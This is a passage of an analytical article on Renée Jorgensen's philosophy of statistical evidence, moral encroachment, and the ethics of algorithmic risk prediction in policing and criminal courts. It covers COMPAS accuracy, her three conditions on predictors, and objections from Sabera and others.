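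Her second reply is that membership in even a relevant group usually gives the defender little evidence about a person. Men committed about 79 per cent of violent crimes in the United States in 2015. But even if a different man had committed each one, only about 0.6 per cent of men would have committed a violent crime that year. Jorgensen concludes that learning a stranger is male can't rationally raise anyone's credence that he is an attacker by more than about 0.006.

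That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the person following her means harm. If 79 per cent of attackers and half of harmless followers are men, learning that the follower is a man should raise her estimate to about 15 per cent. A rise of that size could matter in a close case, though 15 per cent is far from enough to justify attacking him.

Jorgensen has better reasons for caution here. The pedestrian may be counting the same information twice if she already used it when she noticed how the man walked or what he wore. The usual statistics also record whether people have ever been arrested for violence, not whether this man is about to attack.

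The third reply returns to patterned risk. The more a statistic raises suspicion of a group, the more it exposes innocent members to harm, so the moral harm of using it rises along with its value as evidence. Jorgensen expects the harm to match or outweigh the benefit. She gives a good reason to think that both will rise, but not that the harm will always be at least as great as the benefit.

The fourth reply is the most important because it would hold even if the statistics were excellent. Alan doesn't choose his race or how many other people of his race commit crimes, so these facts shouldn't decide whether he keeps his right not to be harmed. A gang jacket is different because Alan can choose whether to wear it, and by wearing it he tells others that he belongs to a violent group. Jorgensen admits that this emphasis on choice fits badly with theories that base rights on the defender's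 evidence. She says that if choice matters this much, there is some reason to prefer another theory of rights.

### Moral encroachment

Jorgensen's position is a form of **moral encroachment**, the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. It resembles pragmatic encroachment, the older view that practical stakes can affect what a person knows or may believe. In *Varieties of moral encroachment* (Jorgensen Bolinger 2020), she distinguishes several versions of the moral view and argues that they address different problems and don't all face the same objections.

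Moral encroachment has moderate and radical versions. Moderate versions appeal to what is morally bad about the actions a belief may lead to. Fritz and Jackson (2020), in *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment*, define radical versions as holding that beliefs themselves can be morally wrong and that this can affect whether they are rational. The philosopher Jaakko Hirvelä lists Jorgensen, Sarah Moss and James Fritz among the moderates, and Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, one of Jorgensen's doctoral supervisors, among the radicals.

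The label fits the 2018 paper. In it, Jorgensen says that beliefs probably can wrong people, but she doesn't use this as a premise. She thinks the woman wrongs Franklin by accepting too quickly that he is staff, even if the woman never hands him a ticket. But this is because accepting it makes the woman ready to treat him as staff, which exposes him to a risk.

Critics of every version object that moral harm can't weaken evidence. Basu reports that they hold that only purely epistemic considerations, those to do with evidence and truth, bear on justification. The woman's mistake, however insulting, didn't change how many of the club's attendants were Black.

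Jorgensen can agree with that. The credence may stay at 0.95, and in her view people may raise their credences to match statistics when they have good reason to think the group is relevant. The harm an error would do affects whether the woman may ignore the remaining 0.05, because acceptance closes an inquiry and the possible harm is relevant to whether it is time to close it. This reply also addresses a challenge that Fritz considers central, explaining why this moral harm counts when a moral bribe for believing something doesn't. The bribe doesn't affect what happens if she acts on the belief and it is false.

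I think the reply succeeds for acceptance, but an opponent can object that the dispute was about belief. If the two are different, the woman may be justified in believing that Franklin is an attendant and unjustified only in relying on that belief. Jorgensen doesn't say whether they are the same. She argues that standards of evidence apply to acceptance either way, so a mistake about when to accept something is a failure of rationality as well as of manners.

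Fritz and Jackson raise a related objection to radical versions of the view that morality affects rational belief. They argue that the main reasons for the view apply to credences too. Jorgensen can treat belief and credence differently in a principled way, because someone who has only a high credence still takes the chance of error into account when deciding what to do.

Quanbeck and Worsnip present a more recent challenge in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (2025). They suggest that evidence sometimes permits more than one attitude, and that practical and moral considerations can then settle which one a person ought to have. Applied to the Cosmos Club, this could mean that the evidence allowed the woman either to believe that Franklin was an attendant or to suspend judgement, and that morality required her to suspend it. She would still have had to keep her ticket until she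 saw a uniform, but she would have made a moral mistake without being irrational. This view and Jorgensen's can both explain why the same evidence is enough for one person and too little for another, so the Hobbyist and Bored cases give no reason to prefer either.

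## When may police and courts use algorithmic predictions about people?

Jorgensen came to predictive policing through her 2018 paper on racial generalisations, before she had published anything about algorithms. In January 2019 she was a guest on *The Precrime Unit*, an episode of the podcast Hi-Phi Nation. For the episode, the host, Barry Lam, spent a week with activists campaigning against the Los Angeles police's prediction programs. She presented her own paper on the subject at Princeton that autumn and at a Harvard workshop on technology in public institutions in January 2020. She has since taught the subject to undergraduates at Michigan. Her CV lists a 2023 seminar, "Data and the Just Society", and a lecture course, "Data Justice", which she has taught three times.

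### Scores from other people's records

Algorithmic predictions about people are older than computers. A tool developed for parole decisions in Chicago in 1933 sorted prisoners into nine groups by features such as marital status, work history and earlier arrests. It then showed the parole board how often past members of a prisoner's group had been arrested again. Most current tools use the same method with more data, and courts in most of the United States consult them on bail, sentencing or parole.

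Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, points out that all these tools rely on actuarial inference, the kind of reasoning that prosecutors used against Alex in the prison yard. It has three steps:

1. This person has feature G.
2. A share x of the people with G have feature F.
3. So confidence that this person has F should be about x.

A risk score is based on what other people did. Critics have objected that judging someone by such a score amounts to treating membership in a reference class as a crime.

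Jorgensen sets aside biased data and unequal error rates, because those are mostly problems with using the tools badly. She asks whether even a well-made tool would violate the right to be treated as an individual. The answer depends on what that right entitles people to, and the judges and philosophers who appeal to it disagree about this.

### Reading the right

She discusses the case of Charles Shonubi, who smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips. To estimate the total amount of heroin for sentencing, prosecutors used the amounts that officers had seized from other couriers at the same airport. The appeal court sent the case back because those figures were about drug trafficking in general and not about Shonubi.

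Jorgensen concludes that what matters is whether the state is responding to what the defendant did, even though the court might seem to be asking for a more personalised decision. An algorithm with a hundred variables can fit a sentence to a defendant more closely than a judge who follows broad categories, and the objection to the algorithm still remains.

The philosophers Antony Duff and Alec Walen argue that respect for citizens requires the state to presume they are law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen thinks this view is on the right track but can't explain what is wrong with using group statistics at sentencing, when a conviction has already defeated the presumption. Other writers understand the right as protection from extra burdens attached to a social identity, or as a claim to an explanation that citizens can use to hold the state to account.

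Jorgensen thinks each of these readings captures part of a broader claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. The criminal law has to be justifiable to each person subject to it, so a good average result isn't enough. In an invented example, a search programme reduces crime, which is worth 2 points to each of a city's 100,000 residents, but it harms each of the 1,000 residents whom the police search by 10 points. The total benefit is 200,000 points and the total harm only 10,000. But each of the 1,000 ends up 8 points worse off, and if they did nothing to bring the searches on themselves, the benefit to their neighbours doesn't justify that loss to them.

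On this reading, some practices that involve no prediction are also unfair. Bail in the United States is typically about $10,000, while the median income of people who stay in jail because they can't pay it is $15,109 a year. Jorgensen thinks cash bail is unfair to them whether a judge or an algorithm sets it.

### Three conditions

Jorgensen argues that a predictor, meaning a variable from which an algorithm calculates a risk score, must meet at least three conditions before the criminal law may use it:

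- **Control:** people must be able to change or avoid it by their own choices.
- **Transparency:** the public must know that it counts, clearly enough to criticise or reform its use.
- **Burdens:** if some people can't avoid extra hassle, risk of false conviction or punishment, the benefits to those same people must outweigh these costs.

Control has to be realistic. A family could in principle leave a high-crime neighbourhood, but few have much chance to. Transparency matters because people can't act to avoid a high score if they don't know what raises it. Despite the names, the control condition, not the burdens condition, corresponds to the burdens test in her work on consent and self-defence.

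Jorgensen explicitly rules out age, along with race and gender, because nobody can avoid it. A law-abiding nineteen-year-old can't do anything to escape extra scrutiny of the young. Because everybody passes through the same ages, that scrutiny might even out over a lifetime, which would answer a complaint about inequality but still wouldn't let the nineteen-year-old avoid it.

She also rules out **postcode**, mainly because it indicates disadvantage. Using it would put people who already live with underfunded schools and few jobs at higher risk of wrongful treatment by the state.

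Jorgensen does not say explicitly whether predictions may use prior convictions. Her principle allows extra burdens that result from a person's own responsible action, and convictions usually result from such action. People can also know in advance that a record will count against them. But nobody can undo a conviction, and she warns that conviction data reflect past bias. She also rules out using previous contact with the police. Her conditions therefore seem to allow some use of a conviction for a crime the person could have avoided, but not of an arrest that did not lead to a conviction. They don't determine how many years a conviction may count for.

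Her own example of a predictor strongly linked to wrongdoing is the bulk purchase of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used in explosives. She says that publicising such a predictor can do more good than harm, but doesn't quite say that the police may use it. Two of her conditions could be met, since buyers control the purchase and a published rule would be transparent. Farmers may have no good substitute, however, so her condition on burdens still matters. A quick licence check would probably meet that condition, since farmers also benefit when there are fewer bombs, but a night in a cell would not.

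### Gaming the predictors

Police forces have a reason to keep predictors secret, because offenders who know them can avoid them and carry on offending. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only when the predictor is weakly linked to the crime, people can change it, changing it is easy, and doing so leaves the criminal conduct as it was. By contrast, applicants who practise for a law school admissions test to raise their scores also improve the reasoning that law schools want.

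If a feature is weakly linked to crime, Jorgensen thinks the state has no good justification for secretly burdening everyone who has it. When those burdens fall mostly on a disadvantaged group, its members can also complain that the state fails to treat them as political equals by using that feature as a predictor.

Jorgensen's fertiliser example is a harder case than she suggests. A bomber who knows the threshold can make several purchases just below it, so publishing the rule makes large purchases a weaker sign of bomb-making. She allows a few exceptions to her objection to secrecy, and the exact threshold might have to be one of them. The police could still announce that they monitor large purchases.

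### How accurate are the tools?

Another argument against transparency is that the best algorithms are too complex to explain. Jorgensen replied in 2021 that criminal courts don't need such algorithms, because complex models predicted arrests no better than simple ones.

Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use for bail, sentencing and parole. She described it as drawing on up to 137 features of a person's file, and *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that its questionnaire has 137 questions for defendants. One asks whether the defendant's parents have ever been to jail, which plainly fails the control condition. The company put the tool's overall accuracy at about 68 per cent. An audit by the news organisation ProPublica found that only 20 per cent of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to be rearrested for violence actually were.

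Jorgensen also cited a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who gave untrained people a few facts about real defendants and asked who would reoffend. She wrote that these people "outperformed COMPAS", with about 68 per cent accuracy against 65. But *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* puts the participants' average accuracy at 62 per cent, slightly below that of COMPAS. The 68 per cent figure comes from taking the majority answer of a small group of participants for each defendant.

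Even that result probably overstates the accuracy of human judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in court, note that Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they were right. People did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. But Jorgensen's reply depends only on the claim that simple algorithms match complex ones. The same experiment supports that claim, since a formula using just age and number of prior convictions did at least as well as COMPAS.

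More recent evidence mostly supports her view of accuracy. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to someone who reoffends than to someone who doesn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values between 0.64 and 0.73 for pretrial tools, but these come from a 2021 review and so describe older systems. They find mixed evidence that machine learning does better, and could identify only one body that uses an advanced form of it, the Pennsylvania parole board.

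Some newer models have much higher scores. In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies and found AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. But they judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and only three had tested a model on outside data. Without such a test, a high AUC may mostly reflect quirks of the model's own dataset.

Language models could change this because they can use written records that older tools ignore, but the evidence so far is mixed. In one test on court data, reported in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's predictions added nothing to what the recorded variables already explained about reoffending, though the model had no rich text to work with. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with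 LLM Text Measures* (2025) concludes that AI measurements of what residents of a low-security correctional facility wrote to one another can be a powerful predictor of reoffending.

If such methods prove reliable, Jorgensen can no longer say that courts have nothing to gain from opaque models. But her second argument doesn't depend on accuracy. Deep learning finds unexpected correlations, so it can attach criminal significance to an act that seemed harmless at the time. People can't plan around a rule that nobody knew about when they acted, which makes the prediction similar to a retroactive law.

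### Street crime and fraud

Jorgensen's conditions rule out most uses of prediction against street crime, such as robbery, burglary and car theft, because they forbid using some of the strongest predictors, including unemployment, low income, poor education and insecure housing. She argues that predicting any one of these offences also has limited value, because it is either very hard (as with homicide) or prevents a fairly small loss to a few people. A tool without these variables might satisfy her conditions, but she doubts that it would predict well enough to be worth using.

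The strongest argument against Jorgensen's position comes from bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied a machine-learning algorithm to real cases. It suggested that better predictions could reduce crime (measured mainly by missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, while narrowing racial disparities. But in the first randomised field trial, judges who saw recommendations from a widely used tool followed them 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates were no different from those of judges who did not see them.

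Courts could instead use low scores only to release people. Jorgensen accepts that this might be an improvement, but worries that it would mainly free people without the markers of disadvantage. Once only marginalised groups remained in jail, the majority could ignore the problem, so she says a partial fix "may well be worse than doing nothing". This argument fits badly with her own principle. A defendant whom a low score would have freed could object to being kept in jail to maintain political pressure for reform, since that would impose a serious burden on one person for the benefit of others.

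Jorgensen is more optimistic about white-collar crime, including wage theft and financial fraud. She says these offences are easier to predict and each have more victims, but she gives no figures. The people who commit them are usually well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than an inconvenience to them and is less likely to add to existing injustice.

This is a good argument for using algorithms to choose which accounts to audit. Jorgensen also mentions convictions and sentences, but the argument is much weaker there, because imprisoning an innocent accountant does more harm than a hassle, even if the accountant is well paid.

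Jorgensen also warns against telling judges that a high score is enough for a harsh decision but not necessary for one. Judges could then still be harsh to people with low scores, so the tool wouldn't restrain their biases and would add its own errors.

### Should prediction be ruled out altogether?

Tashmia Sabera, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks Jorgensen concedes too much. In *Beyond "Fairness"* (2025), Sabera argues that the right to be treated as an individual protects autonomy, which fair distribution can't secure. Treating people as autonomous means holding them responsible for what they have chosen and recognising that they can still choose differently. For instance, someone with violent desires can reflect on them and restrain them.

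Sabera combines this with negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve. On this view, a prediction can't justify any extra punishment, because it concerns something the person hasn't done. Sabera would keep algorithmic predictions out of policing too, but would let governments use algorithms to study the causes of crime and design policies on matters such as poverty and education.

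The argument is strongest on sentencing. Jorgensen lists severity of punishment among the burdens that may be based on a predictor that meets her conditions. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, it is hard to see how one could deserve an extra year because of a forecast. Jorgensen does say punishment after conviction must not be disproportionate. She could answer Sabera by treating desert as an upper limit and letting predictions only reduce a sentence, but that would revive her worry about who benefits from low scores.

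Sabera's case against the control condition is less persuasive. Sabera argues that factors that seem to be under people's control often aren't, since someone from a poor, heavily policed area is more likely to have friends with arrest records. Jorgensen agrees, and rules out the use of friends' arrest records. The objection does show that her test will be hard to apply to less obvious cases, such as a COMPAS question about how often a defendant feels discouraged.

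Sabera also objects that using predictions against fraud but not homicide would punish the less serious crime more harshly. This objection confuses investigation with punishment. A tax office can audit more companies without lengthening anyone's sentence, and murder can still carry the heavier penalty. The objection does apply if courts use the predictions to lengthen sentences for fraud.

Jorgensen and Sabera agree more about suspicious conduct. Sabera accepts preventive detention in rare cases of grave danger if the suspicion is based on what the person has done and not on membership of a group. Stockpiling fertiliser and detonators could meet that standard, and Jorgensen would also allow the police to take such conduct into account.

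### Hotspots and later work

The 2021 paper does not cover programs that predict where crime will happen. *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) is a chapter in the National Academies' proceedings of a workshop that Jorgensen attended in June 2024. According to the chapter, the idea of forecasting crime hotspots by algorithm arose around 2009, and supporters presented it as an objective way to manage officers and address concerns about racial justice.

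By then she had been giving talks on whether predictive hotspot policing can be justified. The resulting article, *Protect, serve, predict?* (2025), starts from the idea that the ethics of policing closely resembles the ethics of defensive harm, where a person may impose proportionate harm on others if necessary to stop an unjust threat. She also discussed the article on the podcast Philosophically Speaking, whose episode summary calls using big data to allocate police attention "morally questionable".

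In January 2023, Jorgensen commented on Seth Lazar's Tanner Lectures at Stanford, "Governing the Algorithmic City". Her response, "Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City", is forthcoming in *The Algorithmic City* from Oxford University Press. Since 2024 she has given the talk "Statistical Discrimination and Disrespect" at Aarhus, Harvard, Berkeley and elsewhere. In April 2026 she gave a keynote at Yale on whether useful predictive models can avoid discriminatory wrongs.
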